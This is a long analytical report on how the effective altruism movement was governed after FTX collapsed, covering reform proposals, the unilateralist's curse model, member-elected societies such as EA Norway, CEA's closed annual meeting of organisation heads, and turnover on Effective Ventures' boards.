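MacAskill called for more large donors, more members giving substantial sums, more public figures and clearer statements from organisations about what they were and were not responsible for. He wanted a large donor to restart regranting, in which a funder gives budgets to many individuals who choose the grants. He expected about half of EV's projects to become separate legal bodies within a year or two and welcomed this. CEA might change its name or split up, and the EA Forum might drop "EA" from its title (he suggested "MoreGood", half seriously) so that outsiders would stop treating posts there as the movement's official view.

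MacAskill himself planned to leave the board of EV's British charity, stop giving the opening and closing talks at EA Global for the time being, and correct journalists who presented him as the movement's leader.

He wanted some things to be done centrally, as optional services. His list included a guide to EA's organisations, a quarterly journal, training for future leaders, and a team that would look for serious risks to the movement itself. Such a team might have asked hard questions about FTX. But if it had no power over anyone, it could only have published its doubts or passed them on, and the organisations taking FTX's money could have ignored them.

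MacAskill most wanted EA to resemble analytic philosophy, the style of philosophy dominant in English-speaking universities. Its philosophers share a method and a set of questions but disagree about nearly all the answers. Most of their shared services began when someone noticed a need. Brian Leiter created an influential ranking of graduate programmes by himself, and David Bourget and David Chalmers built a job board and an index of the literature. The American Philosophical Association runs the largest conferences, but philosophers rarely think about it. MacAskill believed the association had once carried the field's job advertisements and had ceded them to Bourget and Chalmers, whose job board was better.

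The comparison with philosophy works well for ideas and services but badly for money. Hundreds of universities pay philosophers, so no single employer can decide which questions the field studies. If one foundation paid for most philosophy jobs, the field would look much more centralised, even with the same journals and websites. Plant made a similar point and added that the association's members elect its leaders, which MacAskill had not mentioned.

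### The unilateralist's curse

MacAskill also counted the unilateralist's curse as a force in favour of centralisation. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, used a mathematical model to study groups in which any one member can take a step that affects everybody. Even if all the members want only the common good, the step will happen too often, because the member who thinks best of it will take it. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, thought a few would do little harm and imported a dozen or two, and their descendants stripped large areas of farmland.

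The idea comes from auctions, where the winner tends to be the bidder who has most overestimated the prize. Armstrong (2016) noted in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that winning is a sign of having paid too much, since everyone else valued the prize at less. The idea is also the reverse of Condorcet's jury theorem. As a group of reasonable judges grows, its average judgement gets closer to the truth, but its most optimistic judgement gets further away.

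In the model, a project has a true value V, which nobody knows. Each of N people estimates V with a random error and thinks the project is good if that estimate is above zero. Let F(x) be the chance that an error is smaller than x. One person judges a harmful project correctly with probability F(−V), and all N do so with probability F(−V)^N. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore 1 − F(−V)^N.

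Suppose nine people estimate the value of a project whose true value is −1, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Each has an 84 per cent chance of seeing that the project is harmful, so the chance that all nine do is 0.84⁹, or about 21 per cent. If each acts on their own estimate, somebody goes ahead in the other 79 per cent of cases. If they act only when the median estimate is positive, at least five must be wrong for the project to go ahead, which happens less than 1 per cent of the time.

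The same arithmetic applies to good projects when anybody can block them. For a project worth +1, each person has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, and the chance that at least one of the nine people will object is again 79 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues treated this as the same curse in reverse, and gave the example of vetoes in the United Nations Security Council.

| Rule | Project worth −1 goes ahead | Project worth +1 goes ahead |
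|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act alone | 79% | Almost always |
| One named person decides | 16% | 84% |
| The median of nine must be positive | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| Any one of the nine may block | Almost never | 21% |

MacAskill thought EA's culture already guarded against the curse, because people planning something large normally asked many others for their views and held back if most thought it harmful. He wrote that ideally they would follow the median estimate, though he was unsure how often they did. But he thought some members were afraid of acting alone "even in cases where that fear doesn't make sense".

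The model partly supports his remark, depending on how people treat the advice they get. Someone who consults nine people and follows the median opinion will drop hardly any good projects, while someone who treats any serious objection as a veto will drop most of them. A scrupulous newcomer who hears one senior person say "I'd be careful with that" could easily give up, and nobody would ever know about the lost project.

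The loss from this depends on how many of the ideas are good. If projects worth +1 and −1 are equally common, letting anyone act and letting anyone block both gain about 0.1 on average for each project considered. If nine projects in ten are good, letting anyone act gains about 0.8 on average and letting anyone block gains about 0.2. The median rule does better than both in either case. Most members would probably do well to worry less about starting a careers service or reading group, which can close if it goes badly. With research that could help someone make a biological weapon, one mistake might outweigh many successes, so the same timidity would be sensible.

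*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a sceptical post in a neighbouring online community, complains that people mention the curse especially when they want to stop somebody else. Bostrom and colleagues did propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone should become less willing to, for instance by accepting a majority vote. But they warned that if a group is already biased against acting alone, the principle would make the bias worse. They also discussed Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. An EA member who doubted Bankman-Fried in early 2022 might have lost a similar vote.

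It is less clear that fear of the unilateralist's curse was what held EA's members back. A reader who had joined in 2020 said they hadn't started projects because they thought bigger organisations had better connections and seemed to have the matter covered. They also thought members' standards were so high that decent work might not win clients or funding. The reader described the obstacles as a mixture of reputation, money and skill. Reassurance about unilateral action would do little for someone with those worries, but small grants and more patience with imperfect first attempts might help.

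The model also assumes that people's errors are independent. If all nine had read the same authors and made exactly the same mistake, a harmful project would go ahead 16 per cent of the time under every rule in the table. The more alike EA's members are, the less the curse affects them and the less they gain from consulting one another.

A movement with one main funder resembles the second row of the table, in which one person decides. Nine independent funders would move it closer to the first row, because an applicant turned down by eight could still try the ninth. More good projects would get money, but so would many more bad ones. MacAskill acknowledged this trade-off in general terms, writing that a centralised movement has fewer bad projects but also fewer good ones.

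### Plant's score and the members' society

Plant welcomed MacAskill's candour but used the facts he gave to argue against him. He rated EA about 8 on a scale where 1 means that power is evenly spread and 10 means that one person has all of it. Open Philanthropy's share of movement-building money alone would have suggested a 7. A second organisation, EV, controlled the central structures, and all the senior figures on MacAskill's list had worked at one or the other. Plant guessed that environmentalism and feminism would score 2 or 3. He admitted that putting numbers on such things was silly, and the 8 is best read as a strong opinion.

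Plant thought MacAskill had shown only that EA was not a single legal entity, not that power in it was widely shared. A reader answered that money is not the only kind of power. The reader said that EA had many small organisations, nearly all of which wrote their own plans, and that Open Philanthropy could in theory threaten to stop funding any that disobeyed but did not act that way. Both descriptions can be accurate, because people who try to guess what a funder wants still have far more freedom than employees under orders.

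Plant had written that, in his experience, new projects struggled to get money or attention without support from senior people. Ben West, then CEA's interim head, replied that EA had more than 650 group organisers and asked how many had ever met the people on MacAskill's list. West said that he was on the list himself, had not met all the others, and could not even make an organiser change a font. An organiser of the Boston group said that an email from West demanding potatoes at the next meeting would only confuse him, but that if CEA's groups team sent out considered advice on food that favoured potatoes, Boston might well end up eating them. Plant explained that he had meant new kinds of project, which did not include running another local group. He was probably right about those, at least the expensive ones, since MacAskill himself had said that a movement-building project with a budget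 of $1 million a year probably needed Open Philanthropy.

Plant based his remedy on distinguishing central functions from central control. He compared EA to a bicycle wheel. Members sit around the rim, each connected to a few others, and nearly everyone uses the hub, which consists of the main conference, the Forum and the introductory materials. People want to be where everyone else is, so a second hub is unlikely to succeed. Plant thought that the more central a service was, the more people should share control of it, as citizens share control of a state.

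He therefore proposed that CEA become a society like the American Philosophical Association, with members who pay a fee and elect the trustees or officers. It could start by giving a free year of membership to anyone who had attended an EA conference or signed the pledge to give away a tenth of their income. Unlike CEA, the society could honestly claim to speak for its members. People who felt unsure whether they belonged to EA could join.

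Plant was asking for much less than the manifesto had. He said he believed in private philanthropy and did not want collective control of Open Philanthropy's money, so he avoided most of the argument about who owns the donors' fortunes. Leaving that money under private control also made the choice of who could vote less risky, as a commenter pointed out when the idea came up again in 2025. Outsiders have a good reason to infiltrate a body that hands out millions, but the US Chess Federation admits anyone who pays and does not fear a takeover by outsiders.

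Several readers argued that elections would make EA more centralised. Parliaments helped kings raise taxes because subjects with representatives were more willing to pay, and an elected CEA could similarly claim an authority that the existing CEA disowned. Open-source software, by contrast, has very little voting and very little central control. Plant largely accepted this, but replied that CEA already had a leading role and would not lose it soon, so it might as well have a mandate. His proposal is therefore better described as democratisation than decentralisation, since it would have made CEA answerable to more people and perhaps stronger.

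Money was the harder objection. Plant put the movement at perhaps 10,000 people. James Herbert, then co-director of EA Netherlands, mentioned a learned society in Newcastle whose members pay £150 a year. If all 10,000 people had paid that much to CEA, it would have collected £1.5 million, while a single Open Philanthropy grant for CEA was $11 million. CEA would still have needed large donors, who could hire another organisation to run conferences if they disliked what the members chose. Plant answered that donors often support members' societies and that an elected CEA might gain some donors as it lost others. One sympathetic critic thought the members could realistically run activities that needed less money, above all the Forum. Control of the Forum would have been valuable because whoever runs it decides its rules, and much of the argument about EA's leadership took place there.

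Some readers thought that Plant should found the society himself. He had tried a more direct route by applying to join EV's board, and said on the form that he wanted to explore democratic reform of CEA. EV rejected his application at the first stage and told him it could not provide feedback. He was reluctant to work out the details of a society unless people at the centre of EA showed some interest.

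### EA Norway

EA Norway had worked in much this way since 2017. According to Herbert and Bækkelie's *Don't Panic About Democracy in EA* (2025), it had 300 paying members, the equivalent of 3.25 full-time staff and a budget of about 3.8 million kroner (€320,000). Groups in Sweden, Denmark and Finland follow similar rules.

Anyone aged 15 or over who supports the organisation's goals can join for a small yearly fee. On its sign-up form at the University of Oslo, Effektiv Altruisme Norge also asks students to agree to CEA's guiding principles, though they may argue against them. An annual general assembly is the highest authority. Members get at least eight weeks' notice so they can draft proposals, and they receive the accounts and reports at least a week before the meeting.

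*Don't Panic About Democracy in EA* describes how the assembly elects a board of four to six people, whose terms overlap so that some experienced members always remain. The board supervises a general secretary, who runs the staff. The assembly also elects a committee to find candidates for the next election, and two community liaisons to whom members can take complaints in confidence. In the thread under MacAskill's post, a former director added that the liaisons can't hold any other position in the organisation.

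The Norwegian accounts support the objection about fees. According to the same former director, who served from 2018 to 2021, members' fees roughly covered the cost of the assembly, and most of the money came from a CEA grant. To cover the whole budget described in 2025, each of the 300 members would have had to pay more than 12,000 kroner a year. But the board had raised the director's salary from private donors, to diversify its funding and to plan further ahead than CEA's grant periods allowed. These donations also made it easier to disagree with CEA, and contributed as much to the Norwegians' independence as the elections did. The board had decided to return what was left of the grant if it ever found CEA's conditions unacceptable, and could still have kept one employee. It never had to do so, though the Norwegians argued with CEA and pushed for some changes.

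Herbert and Bækkelie took EA Norway's steady funding and its members' careers and donations as evidence that democracy had not slowed it down. The evidence is thin, because nobody knows how EA Norway would have done without elections. One reader of *Don’t Panic About Democracy in EA* observed that a small country has room for only one such organisation, so funders may support it however it is governed.

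A former co-director of EA Germany, which has a similar structure, had a worse experience because the assembly took more work than the meetings of charities without members, and the members contributed little to decisions. The group's programmes were also mostly for newcomers, so the voters were not the people it was trying to serve. Others feared that somebody could pack a small society with recruits who turned up once to vote. In Norway, having to travel to the assembly used to discourage this, but it has met online since the pandemic, which makes attending easier for parents and people outside Oslo, and also for anyone with only a passing interest.

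*Debate Poll*, an April 2025 post, revived Plant's idea by asking whether members should elect some of EA's leaders. It suggested either a "Society of Effective Altruists" alongside CEA or elected seats within CEA itself. One commenter had noticed that elected contact people in the Nordic groups often had little experience because they had held the post for less than a year. Another proposed that national societies send delegates to an international assembly, which would elect CEA's board. Herbert had suggested a similar scheme in 2023, and had noted that most national groups got nearly all their money from CEA, which got nearly all of its own from Open Philanthropy. The delegates would therefore be choosing the board of the organisation that funded them, unless their groups first found other donors, as the Norwegians had for one salary.

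## The closed annual meeting of organisation heads

Many of the senior people on MacAskill's list already met once a year in private. CEA runs the meeting, most recently called the Meta Coordination Forum (not to be confused with the online EA Forum), and invites a few dozen heads of organisations, grantmakers and others who work on the movement as a whole. Opening it up was among the easiest reforms that anyone proposed after FTX collapsed, because CEA could publish a guest list or reserve a seat for an ordinary member without asking donors to give up anything.

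### From the Leaders Forum to the Meta Coordination Forum

CEA launched the event in 2016 as the Leaders Forum, according to the EA Forum's reference page *Meta Coordination Forum*. The first meeting had no particular topic. CEA invited about 100 people, and 62 came. From 2017 CEA focused the event on the movement itself, including its health, direction and the risks to it, and invited fewer people. By 2019 it was inviting 58.

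CEA's staff chose the 58 guests informally. Amy Labenz, who ran the event, drew up a longlist with suggestions from outside advisers. She, Julia Wise and Max Dalton then voted yes, no or maybe on each person, and Labenz made the final decision. Dalton, CEA's interim director at the time, admitted that their own networks had probably biased the result. He said that calling the guests leaders was probably a mistake, and thought it fairest to see them as some people CEA's staff found it useful to bring together.

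CEA renamed the event the Coordination Forum in 2020 and the Meta Coordination Forum in 2022. "Meta" refers to work that builds the movement or a field, rather than direct work on a problem such as malaria. The new names implied less about the guests' status. But according to the reference page, the 2020 change was meant to emphasise "coordination and decision-making", which fits badly with CEA's later insistence that no decisions are made at the meeting.

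### Complaints before and after FTX

In 2019 CEA published the results of a survey of the people it had invited. Of the 56 who received it, 33 answered, including six from Open Philanthropy and four from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford. One reader worked out that about half of the respondents were based in London and 30 per cent around San Francisco, and that organisations concerned with global poverty were mostly missing.

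Readers then asked whether particular organisations had sent anyone. A CEA employee had meant to answer yes or no for each, until one organisation asked him not to. He then could not answer for any of them, because refusing to answer only for that one would have revealed whether it had attended. He explained that some organisations worked mostly with people outside EA and did not want to be publicly associated with it. A reader replied that CEA should either keep such a meeting secret or disclose it fully, because announcing it but withholding the guest list satisfied nobody.

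Some guests had similar worries about EA. One wrote that much of its thinking was very centralised, and another that this led to groupthink. But a third wanted leaders to communicate more with one another, for example on a shared Slack (a workplace messaging service) that people actually used. Critics objected to leaders' private Slack channels for much the same reason they objected to the meeting. Senior people could settle on a common view there without anyone else seeing the arguments for it.

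The complaints became angrier after FTX's bankruptcy. Within a week, a committee member of the Oxford group publicly asked who attended the meeting, who picked them, what they decided and whether CEA was deliberately keeping their names secret. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, replied that the last two meetings he had attended were loose retreats with no official agenda, where guests wrote memos and proposed their own sessions. He said the guests made basically no decisions and met mainly to build trust and work through hard disagreements among people who seemed to get along.

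His account is plausible, and such a retreat would produce little to record in minutes. But the directors can influence the movement without holding a vote. If a dozen of them leave with the same idea about which programmes deserve to grow, each can act on it separately, and to members their decisions will look independent. People who get along are more likely to speak frankly to one another, but a group chosen that way is less likely to include whoever would have objected most strongly to relying on Bankman-Fried.

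In September 2023, James Herbert of EA Netherlands could find public references only to the 2019 and 2020 meetings. Dalton told readers that the most recent meeting was in July 2022, four months before FTX collapsed.

### The 2023 meeting

CEA was much more open about the next edition, planned for late September 2023 near San Francisco. In *Announcing the Meta Coordination Forum 2023*, Thomson, Dalton and Justen (2023) named 31 of the 43 expected attendees. The other 12 had asked CEA not to list them. The organisers hoped to help people doing meta work make better plans for the next two years, through talks by specialists, discussions of disputed questions and an effort to establish who was responsible for which projects.

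The organisers wrote that the meeting was "not a collective decision-making body" and that they expected the guests to arrive and leave with many disagreements. Each guest would decide what to do, and would probably make only small adjustments to plans formed elsewhere. The organisers also conceded that they had an interest in playing down the event, since that would attract less scrutiny, and that the meeting might entrench the guests in their positions.

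The programme did include some collective work near the end, when the guests were to rank proposed projects, discuss the highest-ranked ones and assign each to somebody. The ranking wasn't binding, but many of the guests ran or funded the movement's central organisations, so a founder whose idea they ranked near the bottom could reasonably expect trouble raising money for it.

Thomson and colleagues drew up the guest list in consultation with Claire Zabel and James Snowden of Open Philanthropy, and took suggestions from the first people they invited. Consulting Open Philanthropy was a practical way to find suitable guests, because its staff had assessed grants to most of the organisations concerned, but it also meant that employees of the largest donor helped choose who would discuss the movement's future. At least four of the named guests worked at Open Philanthropy, including Zabel, Snowden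 and its chief executive, Alexander Berger.

MacAskill and Nick Beckstead, who had both worked with the Future Fund, were also on the list. The organisers warned readers that an invitation was "not proof of trustworthiness", which they thought was especially important to make clear after FTX collapsed.

Members could give their views in an online survey open for about a week. The organisers wanted opinions on EA's future, its relationship with AI safety and possible reforms. One member, Edo Arad, publicly posted his answer, in which he wanted EA to keep supporting AI safety but to judge itself by how well its members thought and how much they did, rather than by how far they deferred to a ranking of causes from above. The reference page's list of posts about the meeting includes a summary of the guests' answers to a separate survey, but none of the members' answers.

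The organisers also promised to publish a list of the projects that nobody had taken on. They later dropped the plan, explaining that earlier summaries had attracted little attention, that they would have to ask each project's owner what they could share, and that they were busy with another event. They did publish a brainstorm of some possible projects in November, but it did not show which ones somebody was already pursuing.

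Three months earlier, MacAskill had complained that members who noticed a gap assumed someone central had a reason for leaving it. The missing list of unclaimed projects would have shown them when that was false. The organisers were right about the lack of interest, though. By August 2026, the brainstorm had three comments on the EA Forum and the summary of the guests' opinions had one. The announcement had 44, many of them about who had and had not been invited.

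### Requests for elected or randomly chosen guests

Vaidehi Agarwalla, a member who welcomed the new openness, thought leaders needed somewhere to coordinate but members also needed a continuing, two-way discussion with them. She thought this discussion should help set the leaders' agenda. Ben West of CEA replied that all of CEA's recent larger projects that he could think of had involved user interviews, surveys or both. Michael Plant answered that these were a good start but gave people less of a say than taking part in the conversation, and much less than a vote.

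Others proposed inviting different people. Nathan Young suggested that a few randomly chosen members could attend part of the meeting, although he was not sure he endorsed the idea. Herbert pointed him to an OECD review of nearly 300 citizens' panels and similar bodies. Herbert himself objected that the guests were supposed to be people who built the movement, yet he saw nobody on the public list who was running a national, city or university group.

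Dalton replied that CEA had invited a few such people, including Anne Schulze. Herbert pointed out that Schulze co-directed Effektiv Spenden, a German organisation that raises money for charities. Dalton then named Kuhan Jeyapragasan, who had led the Stanford group, but Herbert thought he had stopped around 2021. Jeyapragasan replied that he had spent most of the past two years building groups at MIT and Harvard, focusing more on AI safety than on EA, and agreed that running a national or city group was different. Dalton conceded that CEA might have got the balance wrong.

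The organiser of a large regional group, posting as Rockwell, made a more detailed case for giving such organisers a seat at the meeting. Dozens of people ran these groups, many of them full-time. They heard daily from members at every level of involvement and compared notes with one another, and larger organisations regularly consulted them. Rockwell argued that organisers' views had changed so much since FTX's collapse that nobody who had been out of the job for more than three to six months could represent them. Rockwell therefore wanted at least one current organiser to attend, ideally nominated by the groups that received CEA's community-building grants.

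Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, asked why this perspective was considered missing, given that several guests had organised groups before or worked closely with people who did. The question was fair, since former organisers may know what local groups need. But Rockwell also wanted a representative whom the group leaders could question afterwards, and a former organiser may not owe them an explanation for what he says on their behalf.

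Herbert took up the idea and suggested that grant recipients could choose one or two delegates by election or by lot. This would have avoided the problem that had stopped Moskovitz, because CEA knew exactly whom it funded. The electorate would have been small and hard to infiltrate. The delegates would have depended on CEA for money, as in his scheme for electing CEA's board, but even a cautious delegate could have reported back.

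Michel Justen, one of the organisers, offered to circulate a written account of the group leaders' views to the guests. He suggested covering changes in members' attitudes that leaders might have missed, and easy things leaders could do to help. Rockwell continued the conversation privately. A memo could inform the guests, but its author would not be there to answer objections.

James Özden noticed that Lewis Bollard, who led Open Philanthropy's work on farmed animals, seemed to be the only guest who worked mainly on animals. Jonas Vollmer, another guest, said that CEA had mostly invited people whose meta work covered several causes, and that it had also left out many who built the AI safety field. Herbert could identify only two guests who had built groups in non-English-speaking countries, where about 40 per cent of respondents to the 2022 survey of EA members lived.

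### What the 2023 invitees thought

Before the meeting, CEA sent a questionnaire to 45 invitees, and 41 answered, mostly in early August. CEA had told them it would take about 30 minutes, a serious underestimate, and some felt rushed. The organisers often used language models to summarise the written answers, then checked and edited most of the summaries. They warned that the averages described the people they had invited and should not be treated as the views of EA or its leaders.

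Only 23 of the 45 answered a second, anonymous questionnaire, in which CEA asked how far "your organization's prioritization ends up deferring to Open Philanthropy", on a scale from 1 for no deference to 7 for total deference. The average was 4.4 for Open Philanthropy and 2.1 for deference to CEA.

The first figure supports Plant's view that power in EA was concentrated around its main funder. Directors usually like to think they set their own priorities, so an average above the midpoint is notable. But almost half of those invited did not answer, and some invitees worked at Open Philanthropy, where the question makes little sense. "Deferring" is also ambiguous. A director might choose 5 because they accept Open Philanthropy's view of AI, since its researchers have studied the matter longer, or because they dropped a project that Open Philanthropy would not fund.

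The figure for CEA weakens the case for spreading influence by letting members elect its board, because these organisations barely deferred to CEA when setting their priorities.

CEA also asked invitees how far they agreed with a series of statements, from 1 for strong disagreement to 7 for strong agreement.

| Statement, shortened | Average |
|---|---|
| EA has a leadership vacuum that someone needs to fill | 4.8 |
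| People in EA should engage more with established institutions and less with one another | 4.9 |
| AI safety should include many more people who are not into EA | 5.7 |
| Most AI safety outreach should avoid presenting EA ideas or assuming EA frameworks | 5.4 |
| Most EA outreach should discuss AI safety | 5.6 |
| The top 20 universities should have separate EA and AI safety groups | 5.4 |
| EA principles should become a core part of the AI safety field | 4.6 |

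The statement about leadership claimed both that there was a vacuum and that somebody should fill it. At least one respondent agreed that there was a vacuum but not that somebody should fill it, preferring that leaders explain more clearly how decentralised EA was. Others doubted that the right people existed to fill it. The average of 4.8 shows only mild agreement, since 4 is the middle of the scale. Still, people whom critics accused of having too much power were inclined to think that nobody was leading. This fits MacAskill's complaint that nobody had the authority to act for EA as a whole.

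Respondents agreed more strongly that AI safety needed more people from outside EA. The statement compared AI safety with global health and animal welfare, where many people work without any interest in EA. The same respondents thought, on average, that 47 per cent of EA's resources should go to reducing existential risk from AI. These views are compatible, but neither required anyone at the meeting to give up influence over AI safety. Whether outsiders gained influence depended on who received money and jobs, and CEA did not ask about this in this part of the survey.

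The respondents also wanted about 12 per cent of resources to go to animals. If CEA had chosen guests in that proportion, around five of the 43 would have worked mainly on animals. CEA had aimed to represent meta work as it was at the time, so the guest list reflected the existing distribution of staff and money more than the distribution the guests preferred.

Respondents said FTX had changed their work to some extent, with an average rating of 4.2 on a scale from 1 (no change) to 7 (very significant change). When CEA asked what they had learned from the year, seven raised points such as better governance, more varied funding, safer ways to report misconduct, and less reliance on a few organisations and people. Elsewhere in the survey, three worried that EA depended too much on Open Philanthropy. These concerns overlapped with the reformers', but did not include their demand for votes.

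One comparison with 2019 suggests that opinions had settled. In both years CEA asked invitees how likely it was that some neglected cause deserved more than 20 per cent of EA's resources, and the median answer fell from 36.5 per cent in 2019 to 10 per cent in 2023. The guests were different, many disliked the question, and a few may have interpreted "cause" more broadly than others. But MacAskill had warned that the founders' priorities could become fixed, and by 2023 the typical invitee thought it unlikely that EA was neglecting such a large cause.

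### The 2024 meeting and the unnamed guests

CEA held the next edition near Santa Cruz, California, in September 2024, and 39 people came. *Announcing the Meta Coordination Forum 2024* (Rodriguez, Thomson and Labenz, 2024) lists 31 of them. The two main themes were EA's brand and its funding, including how to find more donors. The organisers chose guests who could help with those themes, and some were specialists who did not lead an organisation.

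This time the organisers did not survey members beforehand. They announced the event in the week it took place and told readers they would be too busy to reply to comments. A member complained afterwards that CEA could easily have asked members what the guests should discuss. One organiser replied that they had deliberately not asked, because CEA's staff and guests heard from members all the time, but was not confident that this had been the right decision.

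Guy Raveh objected to anonymous guests, as he had in 2023. He thought that anyone who helped shape EA should accept scrutiny, and that those who refused could stay away. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, replied that excluding such people would only slightly inconvenience them, because most of their influence lay outside the meeting. He also asked which of EA's scandals a list of names would have prevented.

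Owen Cotton-Barratt, a former EV trustee whose own conduct had caused one of those scandals, agreed with Nanda that names alone would usually do little, but he could imagine an exception. If EA promoted some way of living, and the owner of the biggest company selling the necessary products had been a guest at its central events, a list would let members notice the connection. A list would also let them notice a large donor's employees, although nobody could have learned from seeing their names at the July 2022 meeting that FTX was misusing its customers' money.

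The case for anonymity was strongest for people whose work depended on others outside EA. A government adviser might lose access if colleagues associated them with EA so soon after FTX. Ollie Rodriguez, an organiser, said that some useful guests would not come if CEA published their names, and offered to explain the benefits of being named to people when they next accepted invitations. CEA could also have published unnamed guests' employers or fields where this would not identify them, which would have answered some of the questions about representation.

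Another dispute concerned Kelsey Piper, a guest who had agreed to be named and who wrote for Future Perfect, a section of Vox that grew out of EA ideas. Chris Leong worried that taking part in leaders' discussions could undermine her reporting, while Nanda thought a journalist would be useful in a discussion of EA's brand. Because Piper was on the published list, Leong could at least raise the question, and readers of Piper's later articles could take the meeting into account.

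CEA judged the event a success. Guests gave it 8.94 out of 10 when asked how likely they were to recommend it, and more than 90 per cent of those who answered said they understood funding and communications better. The organisers also reported plans for joint projects, a greater willingness to speak in public and "new funding leads for organizations". The funding leads show why invitations mattered, even if the guests never decided anything together. A director who meets a grantmaker at a three-day event may leave with an introduction that an uninvited director has to apply for.

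Of the 31 guests named in 2024, 14 had also been on the 2023 list, including MacAskill, Berger, Zabel and Zachary Robinson, who was running CEA by then. Because 12 guests were unnamed in 2023 and eight in 2024, anywhere from 14 to 34 of the 39 guests in 2024 could have attended both years. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who had known EA for years, was surprised that he could not recall much contact with perhaps 30 to 50 per cent of those named.

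Some of the additions addressed earlier complaints. The list included Marcus Davis of Rethink Priorities, which had been left out in 2019; Patrick Gruban of EA Germany, who had noted in 2023 that national organisations had nobody to speak for them; and Jessica McCurdy, who worked with university groups and whom Herbert had suggested inviting. The group leaders therefore got people who knew their work, but CEA still chose them and did not have to explain to the groups if it chose differently the following year.

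### The 2025 memos

The meeting took place again in 2025. The EA Forum's list of related posts has no announcement or guest list for that year, but it includes several memos that guests wrote for the meeting and then published. Their topics included the state of EA-inspired charitable giving and ways for organisations to share promising job applicants.

The most widely read was MacAskill's *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025). It proposed that EA make it a central mission to prepare society for AI at least as capable as people, including neglected questions such as the welfare of AI systems and the risk of coups that use AI. He suggested that these newer subjects make up perhaps 30 per cent of EA's teaching material for newcomers. He also criticised the concern with EA's brand, one of the previous year's two themes, and argued that it had mainly made online discussion duller. He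 wrote that much of the best thinking now happened in person or in private Slack channels and documents.

Publishing the memo let members read and dispute a senior figure's full argument, and by August 2026 the memo had received 81 comments. Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours published a memo on why EA still mattered for AI and also included anonymous comments from other guests, with their permission, so readers could follow a little of the disagreement. Publishing these arguments was more useful than publishing a list of names or an average score, because readers could check the reasons. But it depended on individual guests deciding to publish.

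CEA's disclosures since 2023 had also been voluntary. No rule required it to name guests, consult members or report the outcome of the discussions, and it had already dropped one promised list without consequence. As of August 2026, the EA Forum page listed no post about a meeting that year. CEA had not announced the 2023 and 2024 meetings until September, so the lack of a post does not show whether it held one in 2026.

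## New boards and the break-up of Effective Ventures

EV's trustees had legal power over much of the movement, unlike the guests at CEA's closed meeting, who could only persuade one another. EV was the fiscal sponsor of CEA, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, so these projects could not own property or sign contracts in their own names. Money donated to one of them belonged to EV, which had to spend it on that project. EV's boards could dismiss a project's director, decline a gift to the project or refuse to let it leave EV.

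When FTX collapsed, seven people held those powers over about a dozen projects. The British board had five trustees and the American one had three, with Nick Beckstead on both. Neither charity had a chief executive, so volunteer trustees had to manage the crisis. EV appointed Howie Lempel interim head of the British charity in November 2022 and Zach Robinson, previously Open Philanthropy's chief of staff, interim head of the American one in January 2023.

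Robinson's *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (2024) describes an organisation that had outgrown its management. The trustees spent more time on EV than most trustees spend on their charities, but each project got less attention than it would have from its own board. One in-house lawyer, who started in July 2022, covered every project that operated in Britain, and the American charity had no equivalent. EV had no policy for what to do if one project put the others at risk.

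Beckstead and MacAskill had both worked with FTX's philanthropy, so they recused themselves from matters related to the bankruptcy. That left three British trustees and two American ones to handle them. In February 2023 Owen Cotton-Barratt resigned from the British board over allegations of sexual misconduct, which a law firm investigating for EV found evidence to support. After that, only Claire Zabel and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur then also on OpenAI's board, could act for the British charity on FTX. Both wanted to step down around then but stayed because EV had nobody to replace them.

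The recusals also covered much more than the bankruptcy. According to *Nick Beckstead is leaving the Effective Ventures boards* (2023), many other decisions depended on how FTX's collapse had affected the two charities. For example, a trustee who could not discuss how much money EV might have to repay could hardly judge how much a project could safely spend.

### Trustees joining and leaving

By October 2024 both boards had replaced everyone who served on them in November 2022. *Trustees Effective Ventures Foundation*, an entry in the Charity Commission's public register, gives the exact dates for the three trustees who remain in Britain.

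| Date | British board | American board |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | MacAskill, Beckstead, Cotton-Barratt, McCauley and Zabel in office | Beckstead, Rebecca Kagan and Nicole Ross in office |
| February 2023 | Cotton-Barratt leaves | |
| April 2023 | | Kagan leaves; Robinson and Eli Rose join |
| 23 May 2023 | Lincoln Quirk joins | |
| 23 August 2023 | Beckstead leaves | Beckstead leaves |
| September 2023 | MacAskill leaves | |
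| 1 February 2024 | | Anna Weldon joins |
| 9 February 2024 | Rose and Johnstuart Winchell join | |
| February to April 2024 | McCauley and Zabel leave; Patrick Gruban joins on 20 March; Winchell moves to the American board | Winchell joins |
| By October 2024 | | Ross and Rose have left |

Beckstead stayed for nine months after he had to recuse himself. One reader of the announcement found this very hard to understand and asked why, if replacements were scarce, EV had not made finding them one of its first tasks. MacAskill had likewise planned to stay until EV found new trustees, but he left because the search was taking so long.

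Trustee positions at EV were hard to fill. Even after EV had hired chief executives, the boards met for an hour twice a week for many months. British law makes it very difficult to pay charity trustees, and EV could not show candidates the confidential legal advice they would have needed to understand what they were taking on. The shortage was also partly due to whom EV was willing to accept. It had turned down Michael Plant at the first stage when he applied to join the board and reform CEA.

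EV's final vetting process required candidates to declare their conflicts of interest and list any controversies that might come up about them. EV also interviewed them, took references from people they had not suggested, looked through their social media and consulted CEA's community health team, which handles complaints about members' conduct. Project directors could object to the finalists, but the existing trustees still chose the new ones, as they had before FTX collapsed.

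Kagan left because she disagreed with how the boards were handling the crisis. EV disclosed this when it announced her resignation and invited her to explain further. She planned to, but decided that writing would be bad for her and would not change anything. A year later she published a short statement, *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV* (2024), saying that she had disagreed with both EV's board and the movement's leaders over what they did before the collapse as well as after it. She believed that some leaders had ignored warning signs about Bankman-Fried, promoted him as a good person, and shown no interest in reforms or investigations after the fraud came out. She supported repaying FTX's creditors and breaking up EV. Her account names no individuals and gives no examples, so readers cannot check it, but unlike most other critics, she had seen the boards at work during the crisis.

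### Ties to Open Philanthropy and to EV's own staff

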